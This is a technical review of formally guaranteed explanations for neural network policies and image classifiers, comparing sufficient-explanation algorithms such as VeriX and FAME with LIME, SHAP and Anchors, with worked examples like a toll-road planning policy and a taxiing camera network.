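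The test also has no chance baseline, so it is hard to tell how bad the low percentages are. No GridWorld explanation has fewer than five features, so for a single move LIME and SHAP had to choose at least five of eight. There are 56 ways to choose exactly five. If only one of those sets is sufficient, a random choice succeeds 1.8% of the time, almost exactly SHAP's 2%. With six features to choose, the chance is 1 in 28 (3.6%), and with seven it is 1 in 8 (12.5%). SHAP's selections in GridWorld may therefore be no better than random ones, or worse. LIME's 15% is probably better than chance, though perhaps not by much if many of the sets had seven features or if several sets of the right size were sufficient.

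On TurtleBot, by contrast, LIME and SHAP found a sufficient set 20% and 23% of the time. If only one set of a given size were sufficient, choosing that many of the nine features at random would find it less than 3% of the time, for any size from two to seven. Unless many sets of the right size were sufficient, the LIME and SHAP scores carried information about which features force the robot's action.

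The baseline also matters for longer runs. Two GridWorld steps have 16 inputs and 4,368 ways to choose five of them, 78 times as many as for one step. If there is still only one sufficient set, a random choice is 78 times less likely to find it. LIME's success rate fell by a factor of 15, from 15% to 1%. The sharp decline with length that Bassan and colleagues emphasize is therefore partly due to sufficient sets becoming rarer.

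Scores also handle persistent features poorly. In the vehicle's two-step run, the signal's SHAP score for braking is 5/24 in the first state and 5/12 in the second, where the low speed makes the signal more important. If the scores from both steps are ranked together and only one of the six features can be selected, SHAP picks the signal in the second state. The test rejects this choice because the only single feature that passes is the signal in the first state. With a larger selection, the ranking may unnecessarily include the same lasting feature several times, such as a target coordinate that scores highly at every step but needs fixing only once.

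The missing baseline would be easy to add. The backward method already finds every contrastive explanation for each sequence it solves, so a program could count how many sets of the given size include at least one feature from each explanation. The code and benchmarks published by Bassan and colleagues would be a natural starting point. Another useful test would add features in the order of their scores until the set becomes sufficient, then compare its size with the minimum. This would show how far off a ranking is, whereas the present test records only that it failed.

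### Later work on sequences

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with LIME and SHAP on other agents. *Formal XAI* (Bassan, 2025), a talk on explanations with proofs, includes the 2023 study but otherwise focuses on single decisions. Other researchers have extended sufficient explanations to sequences of decisions by policies for symbolic planning problems.

Some of the work on single decisions could reduce the computation needed to explain sequences. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), by Bassan, Elboher, Ladner and colleagues, replaces the network with a smaller one, built so that any sufficient explanation for the small network is also sufficient for the original. An explanation that is minimal for the small network may include features that are unnecessary for the original, so the algorithm gradually enlarges the network and drops features until the explanation is minimal for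 the original too. The forward method checks one copy of the network at a time, so a similar reduction might work there if it can handle the transition rules.

In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) explain why a run has a certain property, instead of explaining an exact list of actions. The property is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. For a navigating agent, the property could be that it eventually hits an obstacle. An explanation would then contain only what is needed to force the collision, and the agent's route wouldn't matter.

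Their main example is a system that gives two users access to a shared resource. The system is biased against user 2, who can never get access once user 1 has made a request. In the run to be explained, both users make a request at every step, and user 2 never gets access. User 1's request at the first step is sufficient by itself to explain this. A person looking for the fault would learn that this one early request denies user 2 access for the rest of the run.

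Because these runs never end, a minimal explanation may not exist, a problem that runs of $k$ steps don't have. Suppose the property is that user 1 gets access infinitely often. Any infinite set of user 1's requests guarantees it, and removing any one request leaves the set infinite, so there is no minimal explanation. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also allow explanations that are themselves temporal properties, such as "user 1 makes infinitely many requests". They prove that there is always exactly one weakest property that guarantees the outcome. However, this property describes all the input sequences that lead to the outcome. As they point out, it doesn't depend on the particular run, so it explains the system more than what happened in that run.

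They also write that the duality between sufficient and contrastive explanations, which the backward method relies on, fails for reactive systems because of the role of the transition system. But the usual proof works for any transition relation as long as the number of features is finite, as it is in a run of $k$ steps. The proof can break down for infinite runs, where a set that allows a change may not contain a minimal one.

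Frenkel and Rutman Moshe have so far tried their definitions only on small systems that they coded by hand, without neural networks. Their prototype took about 0.4 seconds to check each proposed temporal explanation.

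## Plans produced by a learned planning policy

In automated planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. For each action, a symbolic model lists the facts that must hold beforehand (the preconditions) and the facts that the action changes (the effects). If the effects are certain, the starting state and the actions determine every later state. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux can therefore explain a whole plan using facts about its starting state (*Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, 2023), whereas Bassan and colleagues fix features at every step.

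Write $\pi^n(s)$ for the first $n$ actions that a policy $\pi$ takes from state $s$. A set $z$ of facts that are true in $s$ is a sufficient explanation of the plan if

$$\forall s' \text{ that agree with } z:\quad \pi^n(s') = \pi^n(s)$$

If the plan reaches the goal, such an explanation also proves that the same plan reaches it from every other state with these facts.

### Why "Friday" can go and "sunny" cannot

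Yvette has to take a toll road to reach her holiday destination. She can buy an expensive weekly pass online or pay cash at the gate. Her policy has four rules:

1. If she has passed the gate, has a pass or has cash, drive towards the destination.
2. Otherwise, if she is not at the cash machine, drive there.
3. Otherwise, if it is sunny, withdraw cash.
4. Otherwise, buy a pass online.

It is a sunny Friday, and Yvette is at home with no cash and no pass. The policy's plan is to drive to the cash machine, withdraw cash, drive to the gate, pay, and drive on. The greedy algorithm tries to remove each fact in turn.

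| Fact removed | First action that can change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | none | dropped |
| sunny | second: in rain, she buys a pass | kept |
| no cash | first: with cash, she drives towards the destination | kept |
| no pass | first: with a pass, she drives towards the destination | kept |
| at home | first: at the cash machine, she withdraws cash | kept |

Without "Friday", Yvette's first action is still to drive to the cash machine, whatever the day. The algorithm then updates the known facts to sunny, no cash, no pass and at the cash machine, and finds that these force the withdrawal. The same check shows that the remaining actions are forced too. Without "sunny", the first action is still forced, but the withdrawal is not, because the weather is still unknown when she reaches the machine. The minimal explanation is that it is sunny and that Yvette is at home without cash or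 a pass.

The weather shouldn't matter here, so its presence in the explanation is a useful warning, but the explanation doesn't show how it matters. Selvey and colleagues suggest that a network might have learnt to avoid trips to the cash machine in the rain. The policy above instead drives to the machine in the rain and then buys a pass online, which Yvette could have done at home. The solver finds this case when it tests "sunny", so a tool could show it to the user without extra computation.

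### From a plan to single decisions

The algorithm relies on a theorem. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the plan and let $z_1 = z$. To get $z_{i+1}$, take $z_i$ and overwrite it with the effects of $a_i$. Then

$$z \text{ explains } a_1,\dots,a_n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z_i \text{ explains } a_i \text{ for every } i$$

This works because an action makes the facts it changes known, while all other unknown facts can still take the same values as before. The states that can occur after $i$ actions are therefore exactly those that agree with $z_{i+1}$. If $z_{i+1}$ also allowed states the plan could never reach, the solver might return one of them as a counterexample, and the algorithm would keep a fact it didn't need.

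Each test involves one copy of the network. The algorithm stops testing a fact as soon as one action can change. It also stops once the plan itself has set that fact, because the fact's starting value no longer matters. With $n$ actions and $m$ features, the algorithm needs at most $nm$ tests. For Yvette's five actions and the five facts in the table, the limit is 25 and the algorithm uses 10.

The theorem requires a known symbolic model, because the algorithm has to work out the effects of each action. Those effects must also be unconditional. If the machine gave Yvette cash only when it was stocked, and the explanation didn't specify whether it was stocked, the algorithm could not determine whether she had cash afterwards. Both the actions and the policy must also be deterministic. If effects were random, one starting state could lead to many different plans, and the tests would have to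 cover all of them.

Including knowledge about which states are possible in the tests can shorten explanations. But the overwriting rule may then no longer describe the reachable states exactly, so the algorithm could return an explanation that isn't minimal.

*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) allows actions to have chance effects. The method starts from an outcome and searches a short stretch of the history before it for the action that did most to make it likely. It then finds a sufficient explanation of why the state in which the agent took that action was favourable, and this explanation becomes the outcome to explain in the preceding stretch. In the paper's example, Bob is not hungry in the evening because he ate, and before that he went shopping and filled the fridge. The method identifies the important actions in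 a history but does not prove what made the agent choose them.

### Experiments in four planning domains

Selvey and colleagues tested their algorithm on Action Schema Networks. These networks have a small module for each action and each fact, and they connect each action to the facts in its preconditions or effects. Actions of the same type share weights, so one trained policy can handle problems of different sizes. The researchers trained sparse versions, with many modules pruned away, and used the optimisation solver Gurobi to search for counterexamples.

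In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, and in Gripper, a robot carries balls between two rooms. The n-Puzzle is a sliding-tile puzzle, here with three tiles, and Parking involves rearranging cars along kerbs. The time limit was four hours for each Gripper problem and three hours for each problem in the other three domains.

| Domain | Problems | Solved by the policy | Solved problems explained in time |
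|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2–10 blocks | 90 | 71% | 100% |
| Gripper, 1–15 balls | 15 | 100% | 93% |
| n-Puzzle, 2×2 grid | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Parking, 2 cars and 2–4 kerbs | 22 | 55% | 100% |

The naive method, which unrolls the network, was 5 to 10 times slower. It succeeded on the n-Puzzle and Parking, where plans had at most six actions, but failed on Gripper with more than four balls and on the largest Blocksworld problems.

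The number of solver calls predicts running time poorly. Blocksworld needed between 17 and 2,176 calls per problem and Gripper between 16 and 1,442, yet Gripper scaled worst. Its policy often gives equal scores to picking up different balls, and the constraints that reproduce its tie-breaking rule slow the solver down greatly. In all four domains, the tests tended to get harder as the algorithm removed more facts. The problems were all small. Standard, non-sparse networks could have handled larger puzzles, but they were too big for the solver.

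Explanations were always smaller than the network's input, but this comparison makes them seem more concise than they are. In Gripper, most explanations contained a quarter of the input propositions, those giving the locations of the balls and the robot. In the usual version of Gripper, 13 balls give 56 propositions, and 14 of them state these locations. But only 16 of the 56 are true at the start, so the explanation gives nearly the whole starting state, omitting only that each of the robot's two grippers is free. In the n-Puzzle, explanations contained a small share of the input partly because many input propositions describe the fixed grid.

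Even omitting the free grippers is odd, because the robot needs one to pick up a ball. The solver's constraints presumably exclude a gripper that is neither free nor holding anything, which would narrow the domain of the guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on the solver's numerical accuracy. The solver, Gurobi, approximates the network's exponential functions. Selvey and colleagues excluded eight Blocksworld problems and two Parking problems in which a solver call violated a constraint by more than 0.5. An explanation would be insufficient if the solver missed a counterexample, while a false counterexample only makes the explanation longer than necessary.

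To test the effect of removal order, the researchers ranked the features by how close changing each one came to making the policy choose another action. They then removed them in that order and in reverse. Explanation size and running time changed only moderately, except in Parking. The researchers did not report whether the two orders kept the same facts, which matters more than size or running time to someone looking for a suspicious fact.

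They also explained only plans that reached the goal within 150 steps. This leaves out 29% of Blocksworld problems and 45% of Parking problems, which an overseer would probably care about more. The definition covers a policy that loops, but the number of steps they propose to check is the length of the loop times the number of possible states. They note that a better bound may exist, and one follows from their theorem. Known facts never become unknown, so when a state recurs, $z_i$ contains every fact it contained the first time. A sufficient explanation stays sufficient when facts are added, so $z_i$ forces the same actions on every later lap. It is therefore enough to check the plan up to the first repeated state.

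### An unexpected fact as a warning

Selvey and colleagues argue that if a feature that should be irrelevant appears in a minimal explanation, it "should raise questions about the policy". A longer explanation might include such a feature only because it was not removed. This rule works well for Yvette's weather, where the policy fails a common-sense test and people can spot the failure without knowing anything about neural networks.

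A feature attribution could have given the same warning. Suppose SHAP is used to explain whether the policy produces this exact plan. Suppose also that Yvette starts either at home or at the cash machine, and that each of the four facts in the explanation independently holds half the time. The plan requires all four, so each gets a SHAP score of 15/64, about 0.23, and the day of the week gets 0. But if it is sunny nine days in ten, the weather's score falls to 0.05, much as the speed's score did for the vehicle, while the minimal explanation still includes "sunny". Scores are more likely to hide a dependence on something that rarely changes, and ordinary testing tends to miss that kind of dependence too.

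Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, prove that changing a feature on its own can change the decision exactly when the feature is in every minimal explanation. They call such a feature necessary. Selvey and colleagues say that "sunny" in the explanation means the policy would have decided differently without the sun. That is true for Yvette, but a feature in a minimal explanation is not always necessary. The braking vehicle has the minimal explanation {obstacle, speed}, yet it still brakes if only the obstacle disappears, because the signal is on.

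Rerunning the model with each other value of a feature is enough to show whether the feature is necessary, without a verifier. The same is true of plans. Simulating Yvette's trip once in the rain would have shown that the weather mattered. The computationally demanding tests are needed to find features that matter only in combination with others, and to prove that nothing outside the explanation matters.

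### When the explanation leaves out the suspect feature

A decision can have several minimal explanations, and Selvey and colleagues compute only one. Suppose a different policy sends Yvette from home straight to the gate if she has cash or if it is sunny, and both are true. Leaving her location aside, the minimal explanations of this first move are {cash} and {sunny}. If the algorithm tries to remove "sunny" first, it returns {cash}, which looks sensible but doesn't reveal that the policy would also send her to the gate on a sunny day without cash, when she couldn't pay.

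An easy precaution is to try removing suspect features last. Fewer other features are fixed by then, so a suspect feature that would have stayed if tried earlier will still stay, and some that would have been removed will now stay too. Here the algorithm would drop "cash" and return {sunny}. But the precaution can fail. For the braking vehicle, trying to remove the speed first, then the signal, then the obstacle gives {signal}, which omits the obstacle even though it is relevant.

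Listing every minimal explanation isn't a practical alternative. Saulières and colleagues describe an agent with $n$ features for which any $(n-1)/2$ of the first $n-1$ are enough to guarantee that it can reach its goal on the next move. With 21 features, a single state has 184,756 minimal explanations.

A better approach is to ask directly whether a given feature $t$ occurs in any minimal explanation. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification*, are concerned with sensitive features such as age or gender, where even one minimal explanation containing the feature could show that a decision broke the rules. The question is hard because answering it means deciding whether there is a set of features that works for all possible inputs. For neural networks and random forests, it belongs to a class of problems widely believed to be harder than NP-complete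 ones.

A shortcut makes it more manageable. If a set $X$ containing $t$ is sufficient but becomes insufficient without $t$, then every minimal explanation inside $X$ contains $t$. Two tests per set are therefore enough, and $X$ itself need not be minimal. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, use this in a loop:

1. Guess a set $X$ that contains $t$ and meets all the requirements collected so far.
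2. If $X$ is insufficient, require later guesses to include at least one feature that $X$ left out.
3. If $X$ is sufficient even without $t$, require later guesses to leave out at least one of the other features in $X$.
4. If $X$ is sufficient only with $t$, stop, because $t$ is relevant. If no possible guess remains, $t$ is irrelevant.

Huang, Cooper and colleagues ran this loop on lattice networks, a type of neural network in which raising an input can never lower the predicted class. Queries averaged 1.4 to 8.3 seconds, depending on the dataset. For logical circuits with 183 to 513 features, they gave a logic solver the whole problem all at once. These queries averaged under 25 seconds, but the slowest took almost 16 minutes. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva developed a more general version and tested it on random forests. Neither team tried ordinary neural networks, where each sufficiency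 test is slow.

*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a general query language for such questions. For decision trees and other models whose sufficiency is quick to check, a relevance query in this language needs only a fixed number of calls to a logic solver. Neural policies don't meet that condition, so the result doesn't help with them.

Finding that a feature is relevant isn't always alarming. Of the randomly chosen features, 85% to 100% were relevant in the circuits and 35% to 74% in the lattice networks. The query is most useful for checking a feature that should never affect the decision.

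The explanation of a plan also depends on whether the query covers the whole plan or a single decision. Yvette's plan under the second policy is to drive to the gate, pay and drive on. Paying requires cash, so every explanation of the whole plan includes "cash". Once she has cash, the weather makes no difference, so "sunny" is irrelevant to the whole plan, although it is relevant to the first move. An overseer who asks only about the whole plan would miss the fault, and should also ask about the individual decisions.

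Another option is to check whether the policy uses the weather in any state. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the decision in some state, and they prove that a feature is useful exactly when it is relevant in some state. For a neural policy, a verifier could search for two states that differ only in the weather but lead to different actions. This requires two copies of the network but no search through sets of features. It would find the fault in Yvette's second policy, since without cash or a pass she goes to the gate when it is sunny and to the cash machine when it is raining.

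Capdevielle and Cifuentes also rank features by the number of states in which they are necessary. They compared this ranking with one based on average SHAP scores, using decision trees trained on three datasets. On average, the two rankings shared between 2.7 and 3 of their top three features, though the first feature always differed on the income data. The two approaches can give fairly similar results for a model as a whole, even though their results often differ for single decisions.

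### Unsafe plans with ordinary explanations

Looking for unexpected features can't reveal that a policy ignores something it should use, such as the obstacle sensors in GridWorld. Suppose Yvette's state includes a flood warning for the road to the cash machine, and her policy never uses it. An explanation that she is at home with no cash and no pass looks reasonable, so an overseer has to notice that the warning is missing. Only experiments with human overseers can show how often people notice such omissions. It would help to list in advance which features must affect the plan and which must not, and then check both lists.

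Even a plan that depends on exactly the right facts can be unsafe. Whenever Yvette has neither cash nor a pass, one policy might send her through the barrier without paying, while a sensible policy would have her stop at the cash machine. Both policies can have the same explanation.

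## The cost of a guarantee, from a taxiing network to image classifiers

The GridWorld and TurtleBot networks have eight and nine features. A camera image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the greedy algorithm makes one verifier query per pixel. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the algorithm to a network that helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway.

A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the rest to a greyscale image of 27 by 54 pixels, so the network has 1,458 input features. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a controller steers by that estimate. The network has layers of 20 and 10 neurons and a single output, and its average error is 0.82 metres.

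Because the output is a distance, sufficiency needs a tolerance $\delta$. VeriX also limits the domain of the guarantee to changes of at most $\varepsilon$ in each free pixel. A set $E$ is then sufficient if

$$\forall x:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i \notin E} |x_i - v_i| \le \varepsilon\Big) \;\rightarrow\; |\pi(x) - \pi(v)| \le \delta$$

For the taxiing network, $\varepsilon$ is 5% of the brightness range. VeriX keeps a pixel only when the verifier has found an image in which changing that pixel, along with those already freed, pushes the estimate out of tolerance. The user gets these counterexamples without extra computation.

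Wu and colleagues show the taxiing network's explanations only as pictures, and report explanation sizes only for other networks. The explanations trace the centreline and a more distant line. Some also include a patch of bare ground at the bottom of the image, presumably because the network has to detect that there is no line there.

The proof doesn't support their suggestion that modest changes, such as a difference in brightness caused by the weather, will not compromise taxiing. Weather changes the whole image, while the proof holds the explanation's pixels fixed. If a minimal explanation contains any pixels, at least one 5% change to the whole image must push the estimate out of tolerance, because otherwise the algorithm would have freed every pixel. Uniform brightening may still be harmless, but proving that would take a separate query.

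The running times come from three other taxiing networks, with $\varepsilon$ at 3%:

| Hidden layers | Time per query | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 neurons | 0.02 s | 115 s |
| 30 and 30 neurons | 0.09 s | 387 s |
| two convolutional layers and 20 neurons | 2.6 s | 8,815 s (about 2.4 hours) |

Even two minutes is far too long to explain each camera frame as the aircraft moves, so explanations like these are practical only for inspecting the network beforehand or investigating an incident.

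### Comparison with Anchors and LIME

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with two heuristic methods on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and traffic signs (GTSRB).

| | Digits: pixels kept, of 784 | Time | Signs: pixels kept, of 1,024 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

They also pasted each of Anchors' explanations onto 1,000 other images from the same dataset. Only 37% of the digit explanations and 15% of the sign explanations preserved the label every time. With a new background, the classifier labeled one "keep right" sign "yield" with 99.92% confidence. VeriX scores 100% in the same table, but that figure comes from its proof, which covers changes of 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs. Anchors' explanations were tested on completely different backgrounds, and VeriX's might fail that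 test too. Because the two methods consider different kinds of changes, the sizes of their explanations are also hard to compare.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* used a verifier to check sets of pixels chosen by heuristics, allowing only small changes to the other pixels. Anchors' sets were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 17% of the signs and 3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. However, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) reports that Anchors' sets were sufficient for 98% of digits and 86% of CIFAR-10 photographs, under changes of up to 12%.

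The two studies use different networks and different tests of sufficiency. In the first, a set passes only if the verifier proves it sufficient, and a verifier that relies on bounds can fail to prove this for some sufficient sets. In the second, a set passes unless an attack, a search guided by the network's gradients, finds a counterexample, and an attack can miss counterexamples. For any one network, the true rate of sufficient sets lies between the rates the two tests would give, so a high "faithfulness" score measured by attack does not guarantee that the sets are sufficient.

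### Faster searches

VeriX's successor, VeriX+, reduces the number of queries by trying to free half of the remaining pixels at once. If the verifier proves that the label can't change, a single query frees them all. If not, the algorithm splits the group and tries again. The result is the same as testing one pixel at a time, because the order is the same, but this method needs more queries if every pixel is necessary. VeriX+ also checks the most likely rival label first, since counterexamples usually have that label.

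Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these changes, together with a better order of removal, cut the time for a convolutional traffic-sign network from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the explanation from 569 to 356 pixels. The explanations for the digits hardly shrank, and the researchers suspect that these were already close to the minimum size.

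A large explanation can be a sign that the network's label is wrong. On one digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the label was right and 399 when it was wrong. Size detected wrong labels about as well as the network's own confidence, which requires no extra computation. It did better at detecting images that weren't digits. A traffic sign had a larger explanation than a digit in about 98% of random pairs, and a CIFAR-10 photograph did in 93%.

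The queries for one explanation use the same network and input, differing only in which features are fixed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) treats them as related problems, so the verifier doesn't have to start over for each query.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Most verifiers handle networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But the 30 hidden neurons of the taxiing network have $2^{30}$ on-off patterns, about a billion. Verifiers can usually rule out most of them quickly, but finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

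Finding a minimum explanation is harder still, for the same reason as deciding whether a feature is relevant. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that the problem is complete for the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$. With $n$ features, even guaranteeing an explanation within a factor of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ of the minimum size is as hard. That factor is about 38 for the 1,458 pixels of the taxiing image. These are worst-case results and don't mean that the greedy algorithm's explanations are usually that far from the minimum.

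Exact Shapley values are no easier to compute. Létoffé and colleagues point to a known result on weighted voting games, in which a coalition wins if its members' weights reach a quota. Computing Shapley values for these games is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. A voting game can be treated as a very simple policy that acts when the weights of the features that are on reach the quota. If all the features are on and a missing feature counts as off, the policy's Shapley values are exactly those of the voting game.

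For the same policy, finding a minimum sufficient explanation takes almost no computation. It only requires sorting the features by weight and fixing the heaviest ones until their total reaches the quota. The remaining features can all switch off without stopping the action. With 60 features, this means sorting 60 numbers, whereas the Shapley formula for a single feature has $2^{59}$ terms. So a guaranteed explanation doesn't always take more computation than feature attribution. SHAP seems fast compared with a verifier because it estimates its scores from samples.

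| Task | For a neural network | Why | Easy for |
|---|---|---|---|
| check one set | finding a counterexample is NP-complete | exponentially many on-off patterns | decision trees, linear models, monotonic classifiers |
| find a minimal set | at most one such check per feature | a feature the search had to keep never becomes unnecessary | the same models |
| find a minimum set | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | exponentially many sets, each to be checked over all inputs | linear models with two classes |
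| compute exact Shapley values | at least as hard as counting solutions | the scores depend on every subset of the features | linear regression and decision trees, if the features are independent |

Explanations are easy to compute for some models. In a decision tree, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values rules out every branch that leads to a different output. For a monotonic classifier, checking sufficiency takes only two runs, one with the free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. In linear regression with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

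Sorting also finds minimum explanations for two-class neural additive models, the subject of *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). These models run each feature through its own small network and add up the outputs, so a verifier can find each feature's worst effect separately. A user who needs guarantees could therefore choose such a model from the start. However, it would represent a rule like "brake if an obstacle is near and the speed is high" less flexibly than an ordinary network, because it combines features only in the final sum.

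### Proofs on a simplified network

Another way to save time is to make each query easier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* builds smaller networks by merging neurons that behave alike and replacing the exact outputs with ranges wide enough to cover the error from merging. An explanation passes if the lowest possible score of the actual label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

A simplified example in the paper has three inputs, (0, 1, 1), and two labels. The network gives label 1 a score of 15 and label 2 a score of 46, so it chooses label 2. The table shows the range of each score when some inputs are fixed and the rest vary between 0 and 1:

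| Inputs fixed | Network | Label 1 | Label 2 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second and third | three hidden neurons merged into one | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | proved |
| third | three hidden neurons merged into one | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | unknown |
| third | only two of them merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | proved |

In the second row the ranges overlap, so the small network's result is inconclusive. The algorithm takes a counterexample from the small network and runs it through the original. If the label changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the counterexample exists only because neurons were merged, so the algorithm splits some of them and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% at each step.

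This reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds for traffic signs, which is still almost three hours. The method is most useful when time is limited, because each intermediate explanation is sufficient. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per traffic sign, it reduced the explanation to 231 pixels on average, compared with 502 for the standard search.

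The domains in these experiments are very small. For CIFAR-10, the largest allowed change is 0.001, because the network was not very robust. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps, one step is about 0.004, so the original image is the only one in the domain that an ordinary image file could store. Explanations grow quickly as the domain widens. On the digits, raising the limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 to 219 pixels and doubled the computation time.

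*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole network but replaces exact checks with bounds. For each rival label, it computes a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the actual label's score. This bound shows how much freeing each pixel could help the rival in the worst case. The algorithm can free pixels as long as their combined help to each rival stays within the actual label's margin over that rival.

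In the paper's example, the margins over two rivals are 10 and 20. Freeing pixel A would use 2 of the first margin and 8 of the second, pixel B 7 and 4, and pixel C 3 and 3. The algorithm frees C first because C uses at most 30% of either margin, then A, which uses at most 40%. Together they use 5 and 11. Adding B would bring the first total to 12, which exceeds the margin of 10, so B stays fixed.

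The program must add up the effects, because if it tested each pixel separately and then freed all those that passed, it could get a wrong result. For example, with all three features on, the braking vehicle still brakes if only the signal or only the obstacle changes, but it may not if both change.

After each round, FAME computes tighter bounds by assuming that only the freed pixels and a limited number of others can vary, and then tries to free more. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, it found explanations of 322 pixels in 7 seconds, while VeriX+ kept 338 pixels and took 185 seconds. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME kept 333 pixels and VeriX+ kept 313, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently gives smaller explanations. For small networks, a proof no longer has to take much longer than a heuristic. FAME took 9 seconds on a small digit network,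 about as long as LIME took in the 2022 comparison, although the computers were different.

### The largest networks so far

The saving comes with a weaker form of minimality. FAME's explanations are always sufficient, but they may contain pixels that a better verifier could free, and this problem gets worse as networks get deeper. The largest network in the paper is ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with five convolutional layers, on which exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. With changes of up to two brightness steps, FAME's repeated rounds freed 476 of 1,024 pixels on average and took 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The average reported for the full procedure is 241, even though its extra step can only free more pixels, so the two averages can't describe the same runs. With either average, the explanation contains more than half of the image.

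The traffic-sign classifier in the *VeriX* paper, with 106,416 ReLU neurons, was still the largest network in these studies by neuron count as of March 2026. Wu and colleagues again used bounds instead of exact checks, and each explanation took about 2.4 hours. On a small digit network, bounds of this kind had nearly doubled the size of the explanations, from 181 to 331 pixels.

### Networks trained to explain themselves

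Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search altogether. They train a network to output a label and also a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features above 0.5 form its explanation. During training, each input goes through the network twice. The second time, the features in the explanation keep their values and the others change. The training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{change}} + \xi\, L_{\text{size}}$$

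where the first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises a different label on the second pass, and the third penalises large explanations. Without the third term, the network could simply select every feature.

An explanation then takes a fraction of a millisecond, even for ResNet-50, a much larger network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet dataset. As with FastSVERL, which trains networks to predict Shapley values, most of the work moves into training and the result carries no proof. The researchers tested the explanations with attacks that changed the other pixels by up to 12%:

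| Dataset | Pixels in the explanation | Explanations that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

On ImageNet, almost one in five explanations is known to be insufficient, and the rest have been shown to withstand only one kind of attack. Anchors' explanations withstood it more often, in 88.9% of cases, but contained about 40 times as many pixels.

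A more basic limitation for an overseer is that the method can't explain a finished policy. It produces a different policy, which may behave differently and, on ImageNet, is noticeably less accurate. The method could still help with verification. If a self-explaining network is small enough for a verifier, a single query can check the set of pixels the network outputs, whereas the greedy search may need hundreds of queries. If the set fails, it could be a starting point for adding pixels.

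### What weaker guarantees give up

Most of these results already weaken the original guarantee, since they hold only for small changes to the input. Two other common ways to weaken it are to set the free features to one fixed baseline, such as black pixels, and to require only that the output stay the same with high probability. A toy version of the taxiing camera shows what is lost in each case.

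Suppose the camera has three pixels, left, middle and right, with brightness from 0 to 1. The policy steers straight ahead if the middle pixel is brighter than both others, because the painted line should appear there. The current image is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), so the aircraft goes straight.

| Guarantee | Smallest explanation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| any brightness | all three pixels | nothing |
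| changes of at most 0.3 | middle, or right | a white patch on either side |
| other pixels black | middle | every background except black |
| probability of at least 0.8 | middle | 19% of images with this middle pixel |

With the full guarantee, every pixel must be fixed, because a free outer pixel could turn white and become brighter than the middle one, and a free middle pixel could turn black. If each pixel can change by at most 0.3, the outer pixels can't rise above 0.5 and 0.7, so fixing the middle one at 0.9 is enough. With a limit of 0.2, the explanation is empty, because no allowed change affects the steering. An empty explanation shows the overseer that the decision is robust to changes of that size, but not which pixels the policy uses.

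Testing a set against a black baseline takes only one run of the policy, but the result depends on the baseline color. With a white baseline, the middle pixel alone is not sufficient, and the explanation must include all three pixels. The probability depends on an assumed population of images, much as SHAP scores do. If each outer pixel is independently and equally likely to have any brightness from 0 to 1, each stays below 0.9 with probability 0.9, and both do with probability 0.81.

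An explanation that passes one of these tests may well fail another. Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested a gradient-based method that kept 40% of the pixels in each digit. Its explanations withstood 98% of the attacks that made small changes, but the label stayed the same in only 17% of cases when the other pixels were turned black.

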